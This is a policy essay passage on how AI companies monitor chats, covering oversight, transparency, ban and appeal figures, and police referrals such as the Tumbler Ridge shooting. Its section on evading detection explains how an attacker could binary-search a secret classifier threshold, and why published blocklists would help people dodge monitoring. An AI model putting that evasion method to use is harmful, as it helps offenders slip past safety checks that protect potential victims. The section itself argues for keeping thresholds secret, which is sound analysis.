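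People also seem to find software's decisions fairer when a human is involved. In vignettes about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, people gave the highest fairness scores when a machine made a prediction and a human was closely involved in the decision, and the lowest when the machine decided alone. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* in which people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the people in the case got a hearing before the AI judge, and when its decisions were easier to interpret. A company could therefore make its bans seem fairer by giving users a hearing, even if software decided the appeal. But these experiments measured perceived fairness, so they don't show how many more people would support monitoring.

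No published experiment seems to have varied who oversees an AI company's monitoring. If the American result also applied to AI companies, telling people that a court had approved scanning chats would raise support by roughly 12 points. An auditor paid by the company might well have a smaller effect than a court.

### Whether people have to trust the overseer

One objection is that oversight reassures only people who already trust the overseer. In another survey that month, Pew found that support for the NSA's program was more strongly linked to whether people thought the courts provided adequate oversight than to their other perceptions. 56% said the courts did not set adequate limits. The link is only a correlation, and people who like a program may assume it is well supervised.

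The Dutch evidence is also mixed. Trust in oversight was not significantly linked to acceptance once the analysis included trust in the intelligence service's competence. But Oomens and colleagues cite interviews they published in 2023, in which some participants' trust in oversight mattered more than their trust in the services, because they thought oversight forced the services to be critical of themselves. Trust in an overseer might therefore matter most for people who are unsure about the agency it oversees, and a survey average could hide this.

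Overseers may also misjudge how much others trust them. FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017) draws on interviews with people who work on intelligence oversight across the EU. Almost all interviewees from oversight bodies called their own institutions independent, but some from universities and civil society doubted that they were.

However, distrust does not stop people from wanting a regulator. Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports a May 2026 online survey in which 68% of Canadians thought their governments must heavily regulate AI and technology companies, even if this slows development, while 16% would leave it to the companies. Yet 74% thought no government is equipped to regulate AI quickly enough. These two majorities add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have held both views.

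This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that the public sees oversight as pointless if it distrusts the regulator, because many Canadians apparently prefer a slow regulator to none. But the survey didn't ask about monitoring, and people who want AI companies regulated may not accept what a regulated company does. Some of the 68% may want the government to stop companies from reading chats, and others may want it to make them read more. The doubts were about speed, and a regulator that can't keep up with each new model may still be able to count how often staff open users' chats and ask why.

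Trust in the overseer probably affects how much oversight raises acceptance, even if people who lack that trust still want oversight. An experiment could test this by first asking respondents how much they trust various institutions, then telling each of them that either a court, a government regulator or a panel appointed by the company supervises the scanning. If trust has this effect, naming the court should raise support much more among people who trust courts.

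### Reassurance without protection

A second objection is that a weak overseer may win public support without protecting anyone. In Pew's experiment, the words "with court approval" raised support for a program like the NSA's collection of phone records, although respondents learned nothing about what the court did. The phrase accurately described the NSA program, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had repeatedly approved. This court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved more than 33,900 surveillance applications and rejected 11. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially during review, so the court did not simply approve whatever the government submitted. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk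 collection of phone records.

The best figures on an overseer with little power come from social media. Appeals Centre Europe lets people in the EU challenge decisions by six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but its own decisions are not binding. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In the 2,900 or so cases where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this figure is not the platforms' overall error rate. In nearly 7,400 other cases, the platform sent nothing and the centre decided for the user by default.

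Users who had lost an account fared worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the centre got the content it needed in fewer than 150. In the rest, users could win only a formal decision, and the centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions. Frustrated users complain to it every week. A powerless body may therefore disappoint the people who need it while reassuring the many who never do. If so, a poll of the general public would mostly reflect that reassurance.

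The centre seems to lack power more than independence. According to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, the centre started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funded. Even so, when it could review posts that Meta had removed, it overturned 55% of the decisions on Facebook and 47% on Instagram.

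Human review can give false reassurance too. A 2019 report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex examined six of the London police's trials of live facial recognition. The system produced 42 matches, and officers rejected 16 of them as not credible. They then stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. Newer systems are more accurate, but the officers' check removed only some of the errors. Ben Green, who examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate.

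Legislators can give an overseer more power. According to FRA, a negative opinion from the French commission that examines surveillance requests used to be only advisory but now blocks the request. Since 2018, a Dutch commission has also assessed in advance whether the government's authorisations of surveillance are lawful.

Oversight raises acceptance of monitoring, at least when a survey question mentions a court. Whether that acceptance is evidence of legitimacy depends on what the overseer can do. Researchers could test whether the public notices differences in an overseer's power by telling some respondents that an outside panel can order an AI company to delete a flag, and others that it can only recommend this. If both descriptions raised support equally, a company could gain as much public approval from a powerless panel as from a powerful one, with much less burden on itself.

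### What European human rights law requires of states

The principles of necessity and proportionality help decide whether an act of monitoring goes too far. Oomens and colleagues explain that an operation by an intelligence service is necessary if it is essential to achieving the desired outcome, and proportionate if its benefits outweigh harms such as the loss of privacy. A related principle, subsidiarity, permits an intrusive method only if less intrusive ones are unavailable or insufficient.

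Suppose a reviewer wants to read everything the dismissed man has written in the past two years. If last week's chats make clear that he is writing a novel, reading the rest is unnecessary. If they leave real doubt, reading the rest may be necessary, and also proportionate because lives are at stake. It would hardly be proportionate if the company only suspected him of reselling access to the chatbot, even if it had no other way to prove this.

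The European Court of Human Rights set requirements for independent oversight of mass surveillance in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, a Grand Chamber judgment of May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications after Edward Snowden disclosed it. The court held that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, when the state sets the operation's aim and scope. The state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. An independent authority must supervise the operation, and an independent body must be able to review it afterwards.

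The court divided bulk interception into four stages. The state collects communications, searches them with selectors (search terms such as an email address), has analysts examine the results, and keeps or shares what they find. Each stage is more intrusive than the last, so safeguards matter more at the later stages. Provider monitoring has much the same stages, but uses classifiers instead of selectors.

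Britain's system failed on three points. A minister authorised the warrants, the warrant applications did not include the categories of search terms ("selectors"), and analysts did not need prior internal authorisation to use selectors linked to an identifiable person. The equivalent faults at an AI company would be approving its own scanning, telling no outside authority what kinds of content its classifiers look for before they run, and letting reviewers search for a named user without a colleague's permission. Anthropic's controlled access addresses the third fault, but AI companies generally approve their own scanning.

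The judgment doesn't bind the companies directly, because only states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. It may still affect them indirectly, because states must also protect people's privacy from private organisations. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the court ruled against Romania because its courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had monitored his private messages. If a European state ordered AI companies to scan chats, the order would also have to comply with the convention. But a company in San Francisco that scans chats on its own initiative doesn't have to provide the safeguards in *Big Brother Watch* unless legislation that applies to it requires them.

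### Checks on AI providers in December 2026

Outside groups test AI companies' models for dangerous behaviour, but these tests don't cover whether an employee had a good reason to open someone's chat. The main safeguards against unjustified access are still the companies' own rules, staff and appeals processes.

OpenAI reviews appeals against its own decisions. *Transparency & content moderation* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company "may" notify users of a decision and the reasons for it, and "may" reassess the decision if they appeal. OpenAI's account of how it handles violence states more firmly that the company reviews appeals, but neither source mentions an outside reviewer.

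Anthropic reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violation, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. In the same period, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42% of users' appeals. The two companies ban people for different things, and many of the accounts Anthropic bans may belong to scammers who appeal automatically. But a low success rate could also mean that the reviewers are reluctant to overrule their colleagues, and only an outsider who rechecked a sample of rejected appeals could tell whether they are.

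EU law is starting to add outside checks on AI providers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. An independent auditor must examine the company at least once a year, and it must share data with regulators and vetted researchers, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission can investigate companies and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It shares its investigative powers with Ireland's regulator, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

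These duties may not cover the monitoring of chats. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that OpenAI qualified through ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. Most people's use of the chatbot doesn't necessarily involve a web search, but they argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI may have to consider how scanning and mistaken bans affect privacy and free expression, and the auditor could check how well it did so. The auditor would still not be auditing the flags themselves. The August decision left out Claude and Gemini.

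It is also unclear whether a banned chatbot user can appeal to someone outside the company. The DSA gives users of online platforms, but not search engines, a right to out-of-court settlement. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and other services. It mentions internal complaints and out-of-court settlement, but only for "certain moderation decisions", which it doesn't specify. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't handle disputes with AI providers.

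A complaints system can also work badly. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. The test was small and covered only complaints about what ChatGPT wrote, so OpenAI may treat appeals against bans differently.

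Data protection law applies to chats whether or not the DSA does. Under the GDPR, national regulators can inspect a company, order it to stop using personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The dispute was mainly about training data and children's access, but a regulator could use the same powers against excessive scanning or human review.

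The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) recommends that Canada set up an independent commission to supervise chatbot companies, with independent audits and public reports. Users could complain to an ombudsman with the power to investigate, order companies to comply and impose penalties. In the centre's survey of 1,454 Canadians, 60% supported independent oversight. The survey was about protecting young people from chatbots, so some respondents may have wanted companies to watch users more closely.

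The centre also wants companies to give regulators and accredited researchers anonymised logs of conversations, under a duty of confidentiality. This would help outsiders measure how often classifiers wrongly flag harmless chats, though it would also mean that more people read users' conversations. To find out whether an employee had looked up someone he knew, the commission would need the companies' access logs, with the names of staff and users, because anonymised chats would not show this.

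## Transparency

Independent overseers can check a company's monitoring on the public's behalf, but users can object to it, appeal or leave only if they know about it. Transparency means telling users and the public what the company monitors, under which rules and with what results. A company can disclose only some of this. OpenAI, for example, has described when it reports users to the police, but that description doesn't include a promise to tell those users.

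### Four kinds of disclosure

When a company publishes its rules, anyone can learn in advance what it forbids, how it looks for violations and what happens to people who commit them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains, for instance, that its classifiers are versions of Claude, each designed to detect one type of violation, and that several can run during the same conversation. OpenAI names its detection tools and describes the stages of review. Neither document gives the score at which a classifier raises a flag, and few users will read either one.

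A warning at the point of use also reaches people who never read policies. Google's early chatbot Bard displayed a notice that human reviewers processed conversations to improve the product, and Ali and colleagues found Reddit users who pointed out that ChatGPT had nothing similar. A company can also intervene when someone seems to be misusing its chatbot. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces similar interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. A user whose chat suddenly ends will realise that the software detected something, but won't know whether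 anyone will read the conversation.

Published totals, such as the number of accounts a company bans in six months, let outsiders see the scale of monitoring and how it changes. They don't show whether staff have read a particular user's chats. She needs an individual notice to learn that, and she can't appeal without one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users when a government demands their data. OpenAI (2026) says it will tell the user before disclosing any data unless the law forbids this, and will tell the user later if a gag order expires. It may also withhold notice in exceptional cases, such as emergencies where notice could endanger someone. Anthropic has much the same policy. When the demand comes from a private party in a lawsuit, such as a spouse in a divorce, OpenAI (2026) promises notice "where legally possible and appropriate".

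OpenAI's promise to tell users about government demands for their data doesn't cover its own referrals to the police. The dismissed man will normally hear about a police warrant for his chats. But if OpenAI sends them to the police on its own initiative, he may find out only when officers come to his door, and he may never find out if the police decide he is harmless.

A company could notify people after a delay, as American courts do with wiretaps. A judge must normally have the people named in a wiretap order notified within 90 days of its end, but can postpone this for good reason. Notice of human review is harder because so many people would receive it. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, reviewers read and then cleared the chats of about 990,000 innocent people a year. Notifying all of them would let them complain, but it would also alarm many of them, and some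 might stop writing about lawful subjects. The company could instead let users check in their account settings whether staff have opened their chats, so that only people who want to know find out.

### Which details help people evade detection

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their monitoring secret, which is that offenders could use them. Immediate feedback would probably help an attacker most. Suppose that a classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags everything above a secret threshold, and that an attacker can make a text gradually more suspicious. If the company told him at once whether it had flagged each attempt, he could start in the middle of the range and halve what remained with every try. After k tries he would know the threshold to within

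1 / 2^k,

so ten tries would narrow it down to about a thousandth of the range. If notices took 30 days to arrive, the same ten tries would take ten months. He could speed this up by testing many accounts at once, but every flagged attempt would also give the reviewers something to find.

Publishing a blocklist or a working copy of the classifier would be worse, because someone planning misuse could then test wording at home without risk, as researchers tested images against Apple's NeuralHash. A company should also not disclose how many similar requests it takes before its software flags a pattern, since an organised group could stay just below that number.

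Other details are of little use to an attacker. He can't improve his wording by learning that reviewers dismiss nine out of ten flags, that the company stores flagged chats for two years, or that a third of appeals succeed. Criteria for police referrals are a harder case. If a company promised to report only users who name a target, a method and a time, a careful planner would leave one of them out. OpenAI avoided creating this loophole by announcing that it may report someone without all three. But such a flexible rule also leaves honest users less sure when the company will report them.

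Knowing that a company scans chats is probably the most useful information for a serious attacker, who can respond by running a model on his own computer. But organised groups will assume that the company scans chats whether or not it says so, and hiding it would mainly deceive everyone else. The risk of evasion therefore justifies keeping thresholds and blocklists secret, but it is a poor reason for not publishing error rates.

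### Experiments on disclosure

Openness could make people more or less willing to accept monitoring, depending on what they already believed. Some of the Reddit users thought that ChatGPT tracked their location by GPS without permission. Ali and colleagues judged this unfounded, so accurate information would probably have reassured those users. But DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that many people know very little about what companies do with chats, and they may dislike what they learn.

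Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John found in experiments published in 2019 that telling people why they were shown an online ad could make it more or less effective. People who read that a company had chosen an ad based on their clicks on other websites were about 24% less interested in buying than people who read that it was based on their clicks on the same website, or who read no explanation. But when a real shopping site told customers that it was recommending a product because of their clicks on that site, 11% more of them clicked on it. Disclosure helped when it revealed a use of data that people considered normal and hurt when it revealed one that they didn't, as contextual integrity would predict. By the same logic, users should react better to learning that a company scans for bomb plots within its own service than to learning that it sends chats to the police. The percentages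 don't carry over, because seeing an unwelcome ad is trivial compared with being reported.

Too much detail may also reduce trust. In a 2016 study, René Kizilcec gave 103 students in an online course different amounts of information about how software had adjusted the marks their classmates gave them. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system more if it explained the procedure, but the gain disappeared if they also saw the original marks. The explanation made no difference to students who got the mark they expected. The sample was small, but if chatbot users react similarly, explanations will matter a lot to people who unexpectedly lose an account but little to the majority whom the company never flags.

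Warnings at the point of use needn't deter people. J. Nathan Matias reported in 2019 on an experiment in a large science forum on Reddit, which displayed its rules at the top of a random selection of 2,190 discussions. The notices raised newcomers' compliance with the rules by about 8 percentage points and their participation by 70%. But people on a public forum expect moderators and may be glad of the protection, whereas a notice in a private chat may be the first sign to users that their messages are monitored. Even a reassuring notice can deter people. Eleanor Singer and colleagues found in 1992 that elaborate promises of confidentiality made people less willing to take part in a survey, apparently because they then expected sensitive questions.

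Telling people afterwards may also increase acceptance. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. This is only a correlation, and moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the violation is obvious. In Tran and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT users, notice also made sharing less objectionable, though not acceptable on average.

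### The disclosure of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. In three sentences in the middle, OpenAI disclosed that a small team reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others, that this team can ban them, and that the company may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It added that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". A crime novelist who wanted to know whether anyone might read her drafts had little reason to look for the answer in a post about mental distress.

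Some of the online reaction was angry. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the information as "buried" and quoted seven people. The novelist John Darnielle was sarcastic about the idea that involving the police would help. An AI developer thought OpenAI might already be forwarding interesting chats to the US government, and a public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to write about their clients' cases. Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer, instead called the policy a predictable result of the lawsuits and press campaigns against OpenAI.

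These comments show what kinds of objections people had, but they don't measure public opinion. People who are angry about a policy are more likely to post about it than people who don't mind it, and journalists then pick the most quotable posts. A representative poll that week might have found that most users approved of the policy, or that most had never heard of it.

It is also unclear how much of the anger was about the way OpenAI released the information. Most of the quoted comments were about surveillance or the police, so a prominent announcement might have caused just as much anger, or more. But Al-Sibai points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the same sort of privacy as conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Users who took this as a description of the service had reason to feel misled. An experiment could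 separate objections to the monitoring from objections to how users found out about it. All respondents would imagine using a chatbot whose provider reports imminent threats to the police. A random half would read that they had learned this from a notice when they signed up, and the other half from a news article a year later. If the second group was much more hostile, the surprise would account for the difference.

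### What ChatGPT users wrote on Reddit

Ali and colleagues studied a larger and less selective set of reactions, the 2.5 million posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They used a classifier to pick out 30,240 posts about security or privacy, written by 18,851 people, and read 440 of them closely to draw up a list of topics. GPT-4o then sorted the rest by topic.

The most common concern, in 43.7% of the 30,240 posts, was what personal or confidential data the companies collect. Security came next (28.9%), followed by how companies use the data (22.5%) and transparency and control (11.1%). Some 3,400 posts were about transparency and control, or about one in 750 of everything posted on the forum. Other users may have had the same concern without posting about it, because people mostly visit such a forum to talk about what ChatGPT can do.

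Users who wrote about human review worried about staff who read chats to train the model, not about safety reviewers. The posts end in July 2024, a year before OpenAI's disclosure, so they reveal little about what users think of staff reading chats to prevent violence. They reveal more about how poorly OpenAI explained its data practices. OpenAI had renamed the setting for opting out of training, and one user complained that none of the guides used the new name. Another found references to both old and new data practices on the company's website. Some users asked ChatGPT whether it really deleted their chats, and some of them believed the answer.

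The researchers also tested whether any of 38 events changed what people discussed, using an interrupted time series like the one in Penney's Wikipedia study. Posts about personal data and platform security increased after a bug in March 2023 showed users the titles of other people's chats, and posts about privacy law increased when Italy banned ChatGPT. The same analysis of posts from August 2025 could show whether the disclosure caused a lasting rise in concern or a few days of anger. But it would measure attention more than approval, since posts defending the Italian ban and posts ridiculing it both added to the count.

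### What the published totals show

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. The table shows these figures from late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to early 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
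| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the last six months of the series. The total doesn't distinguish between fraudsters, ordinary people and fake accounts that a program created in bulk. The grounds for a ban may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but by the following January, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The total may therefore include both people who used Claude to write malware and people who only wanted help with homework in a country where it isn't available. The wording changed before the increase, so it can't fully explain it.

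Publishing numbers without explaining them can cause suspicion. Anthropic published the latest figures in July 2026, but they spread widely in China only in October, when developers there were complaining about a new wave of bans. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article whose headline calls the figures outrageous, argues from the low success rate that appeals are almost pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban thousands of innocent people than miss one offender. The figures don't support this, because nearly all appeals ought to fail if nearly all the bans were correct. The rise from 3% to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to admit them.

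Companies have published totals of government requests for longer than totals of bans, with Google starting in 2010. In the table, "content" means what users typed or uploaded and what the model answered, and "non-content" means details such as names and payment information. The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the older ones come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and Anthropic's for late 2025.

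| Requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2024 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content increased elevenfold between the first period and the last. The number of requests alone doesn't show how readily a company complies. In late 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. The table omits national security requests because US law allows companies to publish them only in ranges. OpenAI reported "0-249" for late 2025, so it may have received none, or more than all its other content requests from that half-year combined.

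Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file, and it also counts follow-up reports, so the total isn't a count of offenders. An increase doesn't necessarily mean more abuse either. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described looking only for known images, and 5,005 in the second half, when it described using classifiers as well, so much of the rise may come from better detection.

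The figures that EU law requires can be misleading too. When OpenAI takes several actions against one piece of content, it counts each one separately, and it lists warnings under suspensions of service. A reader could therefore think that a user had lost access when they had only received a warning.

Case studies can give details that ban totals leave out, but companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its misuse reports cover its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Someone who knew about its monitoring only from these reports would think it mainly catches spies and hackers, who can make up only a tiny part of 11.4 million bans.

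### Police referrals and the planned report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the announcement left out, including the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests, the figures for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations the referrals came from. Anthropic's page for late 2025 does not give the number of police referrals.

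For comparison, OpenAI received an average of 87 content and emergency requests per quarter in the first half of 2026. If it received about as many in the third quarter, it reported users to the authorities on its own initiative more than twice as often as governments asked it for content or emergency help. But OpenAI has so far left these referrals out of its regular totals, and its promises to notify users don't cover them.

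Readers can't tell from this number whether the referrals were justified. In the example of a chatbot with a billion users, 7.5% of the people whom reviewers considered dangerous were really planning an attack. At that rate, about 15 of OpenAI's 200 referrals would concern real plots, compared with 180 at a rate of 90%. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian man who denies the accusations against him. According to Rijo, the man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began. The referral in his case therefore can't be one of the 200.

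OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to violence and other safety issues, and include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to any particular figures, so it can choose which findings to share.

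The most useful figures would be counts for every stage: how many conversations the software flagged for violence, how many of those staff read, how many users they banned, and how many they reported to the police. Readers could then work out how often reviewers disagreed with the software, and the counts wouldn't help anyone evade detection. OpenAI could also publish how many referrals it later considered mistaken, though it may often not know, since the police don't have to tell it what they found. Figures for each country would also be useful, but OpenAI would have to group small countries together, because where it had made only one referral, readers could identify the person by combining the figure with a local news story.

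## Reporting users to the police

The public knows little about OpenAI's referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 beyond their number, about 200, but journalists have reconstructed several cases in which an AI company did or didn't call the police. These cases show that referral is the hardest part of provider monitoring to judge, because a company can restore an account it banned by mistake but can't undo an arrest its referral led to, or a shooting that a referral might have prevented.

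### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a Canadian user's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief by Owen and Hayes to two Canadian ministers, says this happened several times. Staff reviewed the conversations and OpenAI banned the account. It didn't tell the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence, its threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police.

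On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) describes many Canadians asking why OpenAI had not alerted the police. On 26 February the company told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria so that it could report users who hadn't stated a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported this account under the new criteria. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact at the company. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

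The case is weak evidence for more scanning, because the scanning worked. Software flagged the conversations, people read them, and the company banned the account. Cheon and colleagues point out that the important factor was OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police. The case also shows that a ban can't be relied on to stop an attack, since the person can keep planning elsewhere.

It is unclear whether a report would have saved anyone. The police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from it, which they later returned. Another warning might have got no more attention than the earlier ones. But officers who knew about the guns might have taken the conversations more seriously than a reviewer who knew only what the user had typed.

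Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In a 1996 study, Susan and Gary LaBine had people read about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. Those who learned that the patient later became violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent than those who read about the same treatment without a violent ending. Judging OpenAI's old threshold fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts its reviewers saw, which OpenAI hasn't published. If they saw 500 that year and only this user went on to attack anyone, a threshold low enough to catch her would have meant OpenAI also reporting 499 other people to the police.

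### The arrest in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later told them that she uses AI like a "diary".

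The messages named a target and a weapon, which gave Anthropic much more evidence than a conversation about guns in general would have. A reviewer who closed the case would have been taking a serious risk with other people's lives. Someone could reasonably think Anthropic was right to report her and still object to what the state did next.

The state charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). In Florida, that can mean up to 15 years in prison. Preventing an attack doesn't require such a charge. For example, a Florida judge can order the police to take a dangerous person's guns for up to a year without a conviction.

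It is also unclear whether writing to a chatbot breaks this law. The statute covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (McArthur, 2022, *Felony or free speech*). The woman was writing to software, but prosecutors can argue that another person could view her messages because Anthropic's staff read flagged chats. On that argument, her threat would be a crime partly because of the monitoring that uncovered it.

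The user's state of mind also matters. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that to convict someone of making a threat, the state must show that they at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see their words as threatening violence. A defendant who thought nobody would read her words could argue that she did not consciously disregard that risk. Surveys suggest that many chatbot users don't know staff can read their chats, so they might be able to use this defence.

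The consequences of a referral depend heavily on who receives it. McArthur found that authorities in the same county had used the same statute to arrest at least two dozen children between the start of 2020 and late 2022, including a boy who had just finished fifth grade. A company can decide what to report, but it can't control whether the local sheriff responds with a conversation or a felony charge.

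### Anthropic's reports in San Francisco

On a Friday in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned him and reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on reporting by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The man told the Standard he had been joking. When the Standard published the story on 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended.

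The delay is hard to reconcile with an imminent threat. Reporting the man on Tuesday was too late if Anthropic believed that he might shoot somebody that weekend. Otherwise, it was applying a looser standard than imminence. Its privacy policy permits this, because it allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, with no requirement that the harm be imminent.

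Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect, criticises Anthropic for refusing to show the police the man's messages after reporting him. The company cited its own policy. Withholding most of a user's chats protects his privacy, since they may cover his health or his marriage. But the police can hardly tell a joke from a plan without reading the messages that prompted the report. A report that names the user but omits those messages may be worst for a harmless user, because officers know where to find him but haven't seen what might clear him.

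Anthropic seems to have reported several other users that year. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), a second-hand account of police records that the Standard reviewed, counts at least nine reports to the San Francisco police about threats to the company. Five of these concerned threats made to Claude or in support chats. In all five, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers or billing addresses, sometimes even though its own security staff doubted the threat.

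One user wrote in capitals that he was taking 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude responded with a suicide helpline and the emergency number, and Anthropic filed its report the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police didn't find the threat credible, since no attack had happened. The police report quotes the user's words, so Anthropic apparently doesn't always withhold messages. Another user, in Oklahoma, threatened to come to the office with his pistol after failing to get a refund. He told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), a brief item on a little-known site, describes a similar case in which South Korean police visited a man and found nothing dangerous.

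All these threats were against Anthropic itself, so they show little about how it treats threats against strangers. Any business that receives a bomb threat may call the police, and few people would expect it to wait for proof. According to Brinsa, days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But a company has reasons to set a lower threshold for threats to its own staff than for threats to a school in another country, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic does.

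Boguslaw also describes an Anthropic security team that tracks "persons of interest" and watches for protests near the company's executives. The protest warning he describes came from an outside alert service, and he gives no example of Anthropic searching chats for critics. Such searches would use safety flags to protect the company's reputation, which purpose limitation is supposed to prevent.

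### Canadian opinion a month after the shooting

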